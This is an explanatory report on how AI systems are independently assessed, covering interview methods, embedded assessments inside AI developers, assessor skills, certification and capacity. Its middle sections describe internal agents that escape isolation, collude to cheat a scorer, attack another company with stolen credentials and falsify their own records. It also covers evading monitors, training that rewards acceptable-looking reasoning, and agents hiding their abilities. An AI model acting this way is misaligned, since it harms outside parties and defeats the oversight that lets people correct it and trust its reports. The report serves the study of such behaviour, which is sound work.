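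The researchers also developed the method while using it. Interviews about the tagging tool shaped the maturity matrix, which they then applied to that same tool. This revealed missing questions, so they revised the protocol before going to the housing agency. This was a sensible way to design the method, but only the housing pilot tested something close to the finished version. Members of the research team did the assessing in both pilots, so nobody knows whether another assessor would have found the same problems. The researchers also didn't compare the framework with another method.

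Some interviewees struggled with the questions, particularly those without a technical background. The housing end-user who had trouble remembering also found the framework so far from their usual way of thinking that "I don't know if I was helpful". The paper attributes individual remarks to only this one of the three end-users, and the other two may have had a different experience. The researchers recommend rephrasing questions for each interviewee and asking people less about stages they hardly know. An assessor could go further and avoid the framework's vocabulary altogether, for example by asking a caseworker whether the old waiting list worked instead of using the term "value proposition".

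Professional assessors were more positive. The paper's abstract mentions six interviews with experts, but its methods section describes two, with a data scientist and a director who both worked in large financial services companies. Each 90-minute interview included a presentation of about ten minutes on the framework. Both experts considered it sound, and one said that experienced professionals would have "definitely no problem" applying it. The data scientist thought the definitions of designer and deployer might be too broad for some organisations, while the director pointed out that real projects often blend stages or return to earlier ones. Neither expert had used the framework on a system, so these are informed first impressions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a real test of effectiveness would take years and would have to compare organisations that adopted the recommendations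 with others that did not.

### People affected by the system

The researchers did not interview anyone who had applied for housing help, although affected people are one of the framework's six roles. Four years earlier, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a study of the algorithm-auditing field, had recommended directly involving the people most likely to be harmed. Research on similar tools often leaves out affected people too. According to *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026), researchers have begun to study what staff think of AI note-taking in social care but have largely neglected the public's views.

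Applicants know things that developers and caseworkers don't. They can say whether the agency recorded the facts correctly, whether the letter explaining the decision made sense, and how hard it was to appeal. An assessor who works only from the agency's records may miss people who gave up because the form was too difficult.

The housing end-user doubted that people in need of housing would understand the interview questions "at all". The protocol's main question for them is how the model could affect them, which is hard to answer if they have never heard of it. It would be better to ask what happened when they applied, what the agency told them, and whether anything in their file was wrong. The assessor can then work out which of these experiences involved the tool. Advocates, such as advisers at a housing charity, could describe patterns across many cases. But they mostly meet people whose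 applications have gone badly, so an assessor should also speak to some applicants chosen at random.

### Checking an interview against other evidence

Interview answers are easier to check when the interviewer has prepared. MITRE's *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* (2025) lists preliminary questions and document collection before the interview. An interviewer who has read the files can ask about particular gaps and dates. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest following up vague written answers with further questions. One supplier, for example, wrote that it managed bias through a mandatory human review. A buyer could ask who does the review, what they look for and how often they change a result, and an assessor could then ask a reviewer the same questions.

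Some participants in the Carnegie Mellon study suggested replacing interviews with emails to save time and money. Emails would work for simple facts, such as a release date, but less well for awkward subjects, because a manager can edit a written answer before the assessor sees it.

The right check depends on the statement. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes six methods for auditing algorithms, each suited to different questions. Examining the code, for instance, helps an assessor understand what a system is meant to optimise, while surveys and interviews gather users' descriptions. For the imagined housing tool, an assessor might proceed like this:

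| Statement | Speaker | Check |
|---|---|---|
| "We dropped an earlier version because it was unfair to disabled people" | Developer | Find the old version's dated test results, then run the same tests on the current version |
| "We consulted caseworkers before we started" | Designer | Ask for notes from the meetings, and ask caseworkers separately what they remember |
| "I always read the file before I accept the ranking" | Caseworker | Watch the caseworker handle several cases, and compare the times in the access log |
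| "The tool is no good with large families" | Caseworker | Test it on large families, and see how often staff overrule it in such cases |

An assessor also needs to look for topics that no interviewee has mentioned. To find them, the assessor can compare the interview notes with the headings in a catalogue that the UK's National Audit Office produced with the audit offices of five other countries. The catalogue covers matters such as data management, control of changes and live operation.

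The same answer from several people may amount to only one piece of evidence. The three staff who built the housing agency's tool had held the same roles on the same project, so they would naturally give the same account of it. Agreement between a developer and a caseworker who rarely meet would be more convincing. The assessor should choose interviewees from a full staff list, see them separately, and keep their managers out of the room. The assessor should also give extra weight to statements that reflect badly on the speaker's own work. The designer of the tagging tool, for example, had little to gain by admitting that nobody wanted it.

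People will be less candid if their employer can identify them. Kim and colleagues promised their interviewees anonymity and left even the participant codes off sensitive quotations, but their template for a real assessment report lists the interviewees and their roles. If there is only one leader, readers could easily guess who made a remark about business pressure. An assessor can list the participants without linking them to particular remarks, and should explain this before the first interview.

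When an interview conflicts with a record, either could be wrong. A caseworker whose logged approvals take three seconds might explain that the team discusses every applicant at a morning meeting and opens the tool afterwards only to enter the decision. The assessor could then attend a few of those meetings and compare the decisions with the log.

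## What can an assessor find by working inside the developer's company?

An assessor who sits in on a caseworkers' meeting can learn things about the housing tool that no test or file would show. An embedded assessment applies the same idea to a company that builds AI models, giving assessors employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents, usually at its offices. METR, the non-profit that assessed GPT-5, took part in three of these assessments in 2026, one at Anthropic and two at OpenAI.

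Remote testing is much narrower than working inside the company. The developer typically saves a version of the model shortly before release and lets the assessor send it queries over the internet. The assessor can learn what the model is able to do, but very little about what the developer does with it.

### Risks that a finished model does not show

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments, and train and monitor other models. These internal agents may have fewer safeguards than the public product, and some can access model weights or start training runs. The damage an agent could do depends on its permissions and on whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved. Developers rely partly on monitors, often AI models, to read records of the agents' work and flag anything suspicious.

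A monitoring system can look nearly complete and still miss the activity that matters most. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, cite OpenAI's report that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. Yet it failed to identify an attack by internal models on another company in July 2026, because the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests involved. (Jacob Charnock also led the earlier paper that proposed access levels AL1 to AL3.)

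Training can cause problems that are hard to see afterwards. Because of a technical error at Anthropic, rewards in 8% of training episodes depended partly on what the model wrote in its private reasoning. Such rewards can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. An assessor who received only the finished model might see acceptable reasoning and have no way of knowing about the error.

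Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before a release. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to do embedded work itself, but the July attack supports it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so an assessment tied to a product launch might never have covered it.

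A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote assessors to examine, but the assessors would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the original. The developer would also have to update the copy whenever the real systems changed.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

Charnock and colleagues describe METR's March 2026 exercise at Anthropic as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. One METR employee, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and security for internal agents to find weaknesses. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and that its staff answered questions throughout.

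Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR announced the exercise. METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6. At least one weakness would have been very hard to spot without inside knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It was a flaw in the monitoring, so querying the finished model would not have revealed it.

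The exercise also gave Anthropic material for improving its monitors, including records of agents carrying out covert attacks. Rein's full findings went into a 26-page report for the company.

This was a small pilot, and Rein examined only some of the systems that protect Anthropic from its own agents. As Charnock and colleagues point out, METR's published account does not mention any check of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. Detecting an attack helps little if nobody reads the warning in time. Nobody ran a remote assessment alongside Rein's, so it is unclear which discoveries required working on site and which required only access to the same systems.

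### Six days at OpenAI

METR's next published assessment followed the July attack. OpenAI had been testing how well tens of thousands of AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It intended to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they began working together to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

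OpenAI brought in two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another independent research organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) answer seven questions that they had agreed with OpenAI. The questions covered which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they worked together or concealed their actions.

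The agreement excluded several other important questions, such as how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went, and how the behaviour had arisen during training. It also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but the assessors did not investigate either. The assessors could give a detailed account of the attack, but because of these limits they could not judge whether OpenAI had dealt with its causes.

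OpenAI originally planned a visit of two days, then invited the assessors back twice.

| Visit | Purpose | Agent transcripts available | AI analysis allowed per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | First analysis | About 285 | 40 million tokens |
| 5–6 August | Find out how OpenAI had put the data together; run more experiments | The same 285 | 180 million tokens |
| 15–16 August | Fill gaps noted in the second draft report | 1,196 more, with some overlap | 400 million tokens |

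The final collection of about 1,300 transcripts recorded the agents' actions and reasoning, and many ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) each. The assessors also had 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The extra visits corrected problems that more time with the first set of data might not have solved. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so that sample could have made participation in the attack look more common than it was. It chose the later set by searching for agents that had used the message board, whether or not they joined the attack. The assessors had also assumed that "PHASEONE", which appeared often in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On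 the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

To find out how much the transcripts were missing, the assessors picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps, so the assessors estimated that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of what the agents did there.

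### What the assessors could not do

The assessors could not query the prototype that had led the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The assessors therefore could not rerun the model under different conditions to test their explanations of its behaviour. They had to infer why it acted as it did mainly from the reasoning it had written at the time.

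They also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They could request datasets, and OpenAI supplied more several times, but its staff retrieved the data. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the assessors saw no sign otherwise. The transcripts were also open to doubt because, in about 7% of them, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions. All the cases the assessors found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

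Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and the assessors could check only part of it by hand.

Some of the helpers' analysis was wrong. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the assessors did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The helpers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The helper's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the assessors asked a second helper to review the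 case, it suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model analysing the evidence, had deliberately deceived them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The assessors caught no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed any. They believe that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. However, the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI, so the realistic alternatives were a much longer or much narrower assessment.

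Being on site made it easier for the assessors to ask questions and get better data. But they worked mainly from records that OpenAI had collected for them, so the assessment was closer to an on-site document review than to an inspection of the company's live systems.

### A second exercise at OpenAI

The other assessment at OpenAI was closer to the Anthropic pilot. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of tests on the company's monitoring, from 21 July to 11 August. Rein came from METR and Adam Kaufman from Redwood Research. They had access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and monitor settings, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

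The assessors wanted to know what share of the agents' work OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. They found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. Embedded assessors have now found previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring at two companies, which makes it less likely that the first result was specific to Anthropic. But Rein took part in both exercises, so it is still uncertain how well other assessors would do.

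### How GovAI would organise the work

Charnock and colleagues published their proposals in September, before the results of the second OpenAI exercise appeared. They divide the planning of an embedded assessment into seven questions.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should assessors examine? | Any internal system or practice | At least the monitoring of agents, the limits on what agents can do, and whether models pursue the aims their developer intends |
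| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, until they meet agreed criteria, or continuously | Continuously |
| When should they assess? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Ongoing work, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
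| What should they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who should hear about serious problems? | Nobody formally, a senior employee, an oversight body, or government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government if those fail |

The paper recommends giving assessors the same access as employees who do similar work, such as the company's risk team or senior alignment researchers. If an assessor asks for more access, the developer should provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. Otherwise, an assessor who finds an unexpected problem might have to stop because the original agreement did not cover the system involved.

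Access to systems, staff and documents is most useful in combination. Suppose a developer states in a document that its monitor catches 80% of harmful actions. An assessor with system access could run new tests through the live monitor to check this figure. The engineers who maintain the monitor could explain which kinds of activity they exempted and where they expect it to fail. The assessor could then check incident reports for those failures.

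Each kind of access has its own drawbacks. Tests on a live monitor could set off false alarms or disrupt other work. Employees might censor themselves around an assessor or move sensitive discussions to channels the assessor cannot see. A company may hesitate to share incident reports because a court could later order their disclosure.

Charnock and colleagues prefer assessors to be present continuously because a company's models, tools and permissions change often. A fixed visit is easier to plan, but the assessors have to guess how much time they need when they don't yet understand the systems, as the extensions at OpenAI showed. A flexible visit ends when the assessors meet agreed criteria, though the two sides may disagree about whether they have. If continuous assessment isn't feasible, Charnock and colleagues suggest flexible visits at regular intervals, with extra ones after important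 events.

Inspectors in other industries already work on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps staff on site at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. International nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits, which give a company less opportunity to fix or hide problems first.

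These examples show that outsiders can work inside sensitive organisations for years, but they are less useful as a guide to judging an AI company. A bank examiner has legal authority and can compare a bank's accounts with established rules. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI entered by invitation, and people have not yet agreed how much monitoring of AI agents is enough.

### Leaks, staff time and outdated findings

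Working on site increases some risks of leaks and reduces others. An embedded assessor may overhear conversations about unrelated projects or learn how the company's engineers solve problems, and could later use that knowledge at a competitor. But with remote access, the developer has to send login details or sensitive data to an organisation whose security it does not control. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a later incident, had probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the incidents show why a developer might prefer assessors to use the developer's computers.

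Companies can reduce the risk on site by supervising assessors, keeping them away from unrelated work and checking what they take out. The European Central Bank's inspectors, for example, work in a lockable room with read-only access to a bank's systems. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they supervised. A similar rule could stop assessors from moving straight to a rival AI company.

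These protections can make the assessment worse if a company applies them too strictly. An employee may not speak freely about a safety problem in front of an escort, and an assessor confined to one team's files cannot trace a problem into another team's systems. Logging assessors' actions would protect the company and interfere less than restricting each step in advance.

Like other kinds of deep access, embedded assessments take up staff time. OpenAI's researchers had to answer questions and collect data while still investigating the attack. Charnock and colleagues reply that much of the preparation is like onboarding a new employee, and they expect the benefits to substantially outweigh the burden. This is plausible for a company whose agents could cause serious damage, especially since OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays" to its research. But nobody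 has measured the staff time, and it is impossible to say whether embedded assessors would have prevented that attack.

The burden on assessors may be heavier, because few organisations can do this work and a team working inside one company has less time to test other companies' models.

Findings can also go out of date before anyone outside the company reads them. Rein and Kaufman examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July and did not evaluate changes already under way. METR published its account three months later, on 22 October. The findings may still help other companies look for similar mistakes, but readers cannot use them to judge how well OpenAI's monitoring works now.

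A continuous presence would largely solve this problem, because assessors could check each repair and test the system again after a major change. It would also bring them closer to the people they are judging, which might make it harder to write a damaging report. Charnock et al. suggest that the assessors' colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings.

### Access is not evidence

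*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the US think tank Brookings, discusses how to make outside assessments useful now that key companies have committed to giving access. The distinction between access and evidence matters because a company can truthfully say that independent experts spent a month in its offices, even if those experts asked poor questions or lacked time to examine the answers.

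If assessors report only that they had full access to a company's monitoring and found no serious problem, a reader can't tell whether they tested it thoroughly or just read its manual. The reader would learn much more if they reported that, on a particular date, they ran 200 imitation attacks of five kinds through the monitor and it flagged 150. That result would still apply only to those kinds of attack and that version of the monitor.

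The OpenAI investigation shows the difference between access and evidence. The assessors had access to 1,300 transcripts. The 100 randomly chosen messages turned part of that access into evidence, because the assessors could use them to estimate how much was missing. But for many of their anecdotes about individual agents, they had to rely on an AI helper's summary because they had not read enough of the transcript to verify it.

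Charnock and colleagues would address this by having assessors publish their scope, evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations that the company has not carried out. Readers could then see what supports each conclusion, but the assessment methods also need improvement. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Huo (2026) describes widespread questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field.

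Assessors can also gather good evidence about the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a team inside the company that supplies the housing tool's language model might establish that the company controls its agents well, but the team still wouldn't know whether the tool puts the right families at the top of the list. An assessor can find that out only at the agency.

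## What skills does an assessment team need, and who has them?

An assessor with access to the agency, or to an AI company, still has to know what to look for. Suppose a hospital group offers a triage tool on its website. Patients describe their symptoms, and a language model assigns each patient to emergency, same-day or routine care. A team would need six kinds of skill to assess this tool.

| Competence | What it lets the team do | What a team without it could miss |
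|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and statistics | Measure error rates and judge whether a result could be chance | The tool is right for 98% of patients but misses every emergency |
| Software and security | Follow data through the system and try to break it | The web form cuts off long messages, so the model never sees the chest pain mentioned at the end |
| Law and data protection | Work out which rules apply and whether the hospital follows them | A supplier keeps patients' messages without any right to do so |
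| Knowledge of the field of use | Decide what the right answer is and which errors matter | The answer key treats a heart attack without chest pain as routine |
| Interviewing | Find out how people really use the system | Nurses have stopped reading "same-day" cases because so many are trivial |
| Test design | Choose cases that resemble real use and could expose a fault | Doctors wrote the test messages, so every message mentions all the important symptoms |

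The first of these faults is easy to overlook. If 2 patients in 100 have an emergency, a tool that always answers "routine" will be right about the other 98. A statistician would ask what share of the emergencies the tool caught, but would need a clinician to say which cases were emergencies.

An assessment team should include a specialist in test design. In the British trial of medical chatbots, users often left out facts that the models needed, and a test written by doctors would hide this problem. Models may also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks under different user identities. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an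 AI company. Someone testing the triage tool should therefore write as a patient would.

One person can cover several of these fields, so a small system may not need six people. But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko of auditing around 30 AI companies, argues that the assessment team's expertise should match the development team's, role for role, because assessors can't audit a role that none of them could fill.

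This is good advice for finding the cause of a fault. If the triage tool underestimates how ill children are, someone who has prepared training data is more likely to discover that the records came from adult clinics. But a test can reveal the fault even if nobody on the team has done that job. Copying the developer's staff list can also reproduce its gaps. If no nurse helped build the tool, an assessment team matched to that list would have no nurse. A mixture of backgrounds also doesn't guarantee an accurate result, as the disagreement among SINTEF's three analysts showed.

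### What a team can safely borrow

Developers and users can supply much of the factual knowledge, such as where the logs are and how nurses use the tool on a busy Monday. A team can accept this help without losing its independence, as long as it checks the important facts.

The team should bring its own people for the decisions that determine the verdict: which cases to test, what counts as a pass, and whether the developer's figures are sound. Suppose a team assessing a hospital's AI tool has no clinician and asks the developer's medical adviser to mark the tool's answers. An adviser who also wrote the tool's rules would probably mark its mistakes as correct. A nurse at the hospital would be a better choice, but might hesitate to criticise a system their manager bought. An outside clinician would avoid both problems.

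Even highly skilled assessors sometimes rely heavily on the developer. METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it knew about earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own. It was open about its reliance on Anthropic, and its staff have the experience to notice an implausible score. A less experienced team with the same material could do little more than repeat the company's account.

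Giving advice can also compromise an assessor's independence. *Can AI be Auditable?* warns of a serious conflict of interest when the same people work as both auditors and consultants. A firm that advised the hospital on repairing its triage tool would be judging its own advice if it later audited the tool.

### When practitioners classify their own systems

Legal knowledge may be the skill that teams are most tempted to replace with a form. *Self-Service or Not?* shows some of the difficulties of doing so. The researchers built a web tool that uses answers to a series of questions to place an AI system in one of the EU AI Act's risk categories. They tested it with employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. In the first phase, 11 people each classified a real system from their own work, sharing their screens while researchers watched. In the second, 67 people used a revised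 version of the tool on their own.

The study does not report how often practitioners classified systems correctly, but the researchers saw several people misread the law and reach the wrong category. In a follow-up survey after the first phase, only half of respondents said they felt confident classifying a system with the tool on their own.

The mistakes and difficulties had several sources:

- **Familiar terms with unfamiliar definitions.** Whether a system is high-risk can depend on whether it is a "safety component". The Act defines this term differently from some other EU laws, including the one on machinery. Someone who knows the machinery definition could apply it and never notice the error.
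- **Other product laws.** A system can be high-risk because one of 20 other laws requires an outside body to check it or the product that contains it. To answer this question, people need to know the scope and procedures of each law.
- **Misuse.** When the tool asked about prohibited practices, several people considered how someone might misuse their system, although the question concerned its intended use.
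- **Unclear purpose.** People struggled to classify systems that were unfinished or had many functions.

In the second phase, 21 of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the question about other product laws. That question would also apply to the triage tool. The Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, but the tool might also count as a medical device, and a separate law covers those.

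Participants in the second phase rated having an expert available as the most helpful form of support, yet only about 9% opened the expert's contact details. The researchers suggest that an expert is very helpful to people who need one and irrelevant to the rest. Another reason may be that people who have misread a term without noticing have no reason to ask for help. An assessment team should therefore have its lawyer review the classification even when everyone else thinks it is obvious.

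Nobody compared the answers of people who had expert help with those of people who did not, so the effect of that help on accuracy is unknown. In the first phase of the study, researchers sometimes explained a question when asked, and only a quarter of participants later said the wording had caused difficulty. The explanations may have helped, but the study had no control group to test this. In the second phase, worked examples and definitions were the most popular support, and links to the text of the law were the least effective.

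### How assessors could prove their competence

In established fields, a client can check an assessor's training. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* gives the example of aviation, where third-party auditors under the US regulator's certification scheme must complete a course on a particular quality standard. AI assessment has no requirements as settled as these. More than half of the documents reviewed in the paper did not specify who should do the auditing, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so these figures reflect a young research field more than commercial practice.

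Existing rules contain little detail on personal qualifications. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for adequately qualified outside evaluators, and for evaluation teams with both technical skill and knowledge of the risk being evaluated. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluations, focuses on working conditions. As described in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the standard is that an evaluator needs enough access, computing power and time, and the freedom to choose methods and present results.

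California has started by requiring anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit there to be on a state registry from 1 January 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists duties of independence, objectivity and integrity, and a way for the public to report misconduct. It mentions no exam or minimum training, although the state agency can add regulations. The hospital would learn from a registration number where to complain about an assessor, but very little about whether the assessor can calculate an error rate.

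Business groups raised this objection before the law passed. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a registry without clear standards would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The Chamber had an interest in avoiding new rules for its members, but the criticism is sound as long as registration requires no proof of skill. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) also covers a companion law, which creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems. The state could use that framework to ask for proof of skill.

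Brundage and colleagues propose a fuller certification system, in which individuals would earn a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then add higher tiers and endorsements in specialities. Organisations could also need accreditation for some work, such as government contracts. Requirements would start at an achievable level and rise gradually.

The value of a certificate depends on the test required to earn it. Written exams can test knowledge of law and audit procedure, but they cannot show whether someone would notice that a web form cuts off patients' messages. In a practical exam, examiners could give candidates a system with planted faults, as researchers did with the stroke models, and count both the faults they find and the false ones they report.

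### Too few people for the most advanced models

Demand for skilled assessors is growing quickly. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of major AI developers. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, calls the law fairly light because it measures companies against their own promises. A bill in Massachusetts would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If the bill covered five developers and each needed one evaluation per round, assessors would have to complete about 15 risk evaluations and five compliance audits a year.

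The organisations that could do this work are small. METR has 35 staff and offers salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report relaying a Business Insider article. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wants a team many times larger and says METR can raise the money but can't find the people. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whose courses teach some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved.

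Building new organisations is expensive as well. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years and had raised $7.5 million by January. The $13 million comes to about $460,000 per person per year, including all operating costs.

Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting assessors from universities. Many graduate students and academics already have the technical skills, so they would mainly need training in audit methods, and some would welcome the income. This looks like the quickest way to find more assessors, although a researcher who hopes to work for an AI company later might be reluctant to publish a damaging report about it.

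More staff would not fully solve the problem, because the tests are falling behind the models. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were warning that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Writing harder tasks takes the same scarce specialists.

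### Who controls the means to assess

Skilled people may still be unable to assess a system independently if someone else owns the computers and decides who can use the model. Adan and colleagues examine this problem with a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into design authority, which is deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is controlling the computing power, data, funding and access to models. Access covers the terms on which evaluators get these resources. Adequacy is whether an evaluation is good enough for its purpose, and independence is whether the evaluators can choose, run, publish and continue their work without anyone's approval.

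The researchers applied the framework to 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025 and to three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, and found four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who designs the tests | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mainly outsiders | Outsiders | Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona |
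| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others | AfroBench, which tests models in 64 African languages, relied on temporary credits from two providers |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | A South African team used its own hardware and paid cloud services to test how models read sentiment |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office ran tests that other institutes had designed |

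The Barcelona study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so money for hardware was not always the obstacle. Adan and colleagues conclude that the African hospitals lacked the combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority needed to lead the evaluation.

No project rated above partial independence unless it controlled its resources as well as its test design. Only two projects, in Uganda and South Africa, rated high. The researchers admit that this result is partly due to their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. All 12 projects ran on temporary resources, and the researchers treat a grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, so even a "high" rating can end with the funding.

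The joint tests had a similar division of roles among ten institutes, most of them from rich countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili in one exercise and designed tasks about fraud and phishing for the next, but there is no record that it ran a model in either. Canada also has no recorded model runs, so national income doesn't fully explain the pattern. Both countries may have chosen their roles, but the published documents don't show whether they did.

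The division may affect accuracy. In the later exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and Kenya had contributed tasks but did not control the scoring. If a Kenyan hospital bought the triage tool, its assessors would need Kiswahili-speaking clinicians with the power to correct a bad scoring method. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant have direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the evaluation.

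### Can AI fill the gap?

AI can take over much of the reading. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, asked several models to find misbehaviour in AI agents' records, which human reviewers had already labelled. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of records without misbehaviour, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. Most of the hidden-ability cases came from agents that researchers had told to underperform, so a model might be worse at detecting agents that underperform unprompted.

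A 5% false-alarm rate creates a lot of review work when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an assessor has 100,000 records and agents hid their abilities in 100 of them. The AI would flag 80 of these and miss 20. It would also flag 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 records. A person would have to read all 5,075 flagged records to find the 80 real cases.

The same tool is much better at estimating how common a behaviour is. If *p* is the true share of bad records and *f* is the share that the AI flags, then:

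*f* = 0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

Rearranging gives *p* = (*f* − 0.05)/0.75. If the AI flags 12.5% of the records, the assessor can estimate that about 10% are bad without reading them all. Hall and Thompson therefore consider AI extremely useful for measuring prevalence but unsuitable where an assessor must catch nearly every case. When the behaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can badly distort the estimate. If the true share is 0.1% and the false-alarm rate is 5.1% instead of 5%, the formula gives about 0.23%, more than double the true share. An assessor therefore has to measure the error rates on a labelled sample from the system under assessment, which again requires skilled people.

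AI can also help with legal classification. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested an AI system on sorting scenarios into the EU AI Act's risk levels. For high-risk scenarios, it scored 0.85 out of 1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. That would make it a reasonable first check. However, the researchers generated the scenarios for the benchmark, and the practitioners in the company study struggled most with systems whose purpose was still unclear.

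Designing tests has proved much harder to automate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to invent new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Answers to these tasks can't be checked automatically, and the same is true of much of an assessor's work. An AI could write 10,000 patient messages for the triage tool in an afternoon, but a nurse would still have to judge whether patients write like that.

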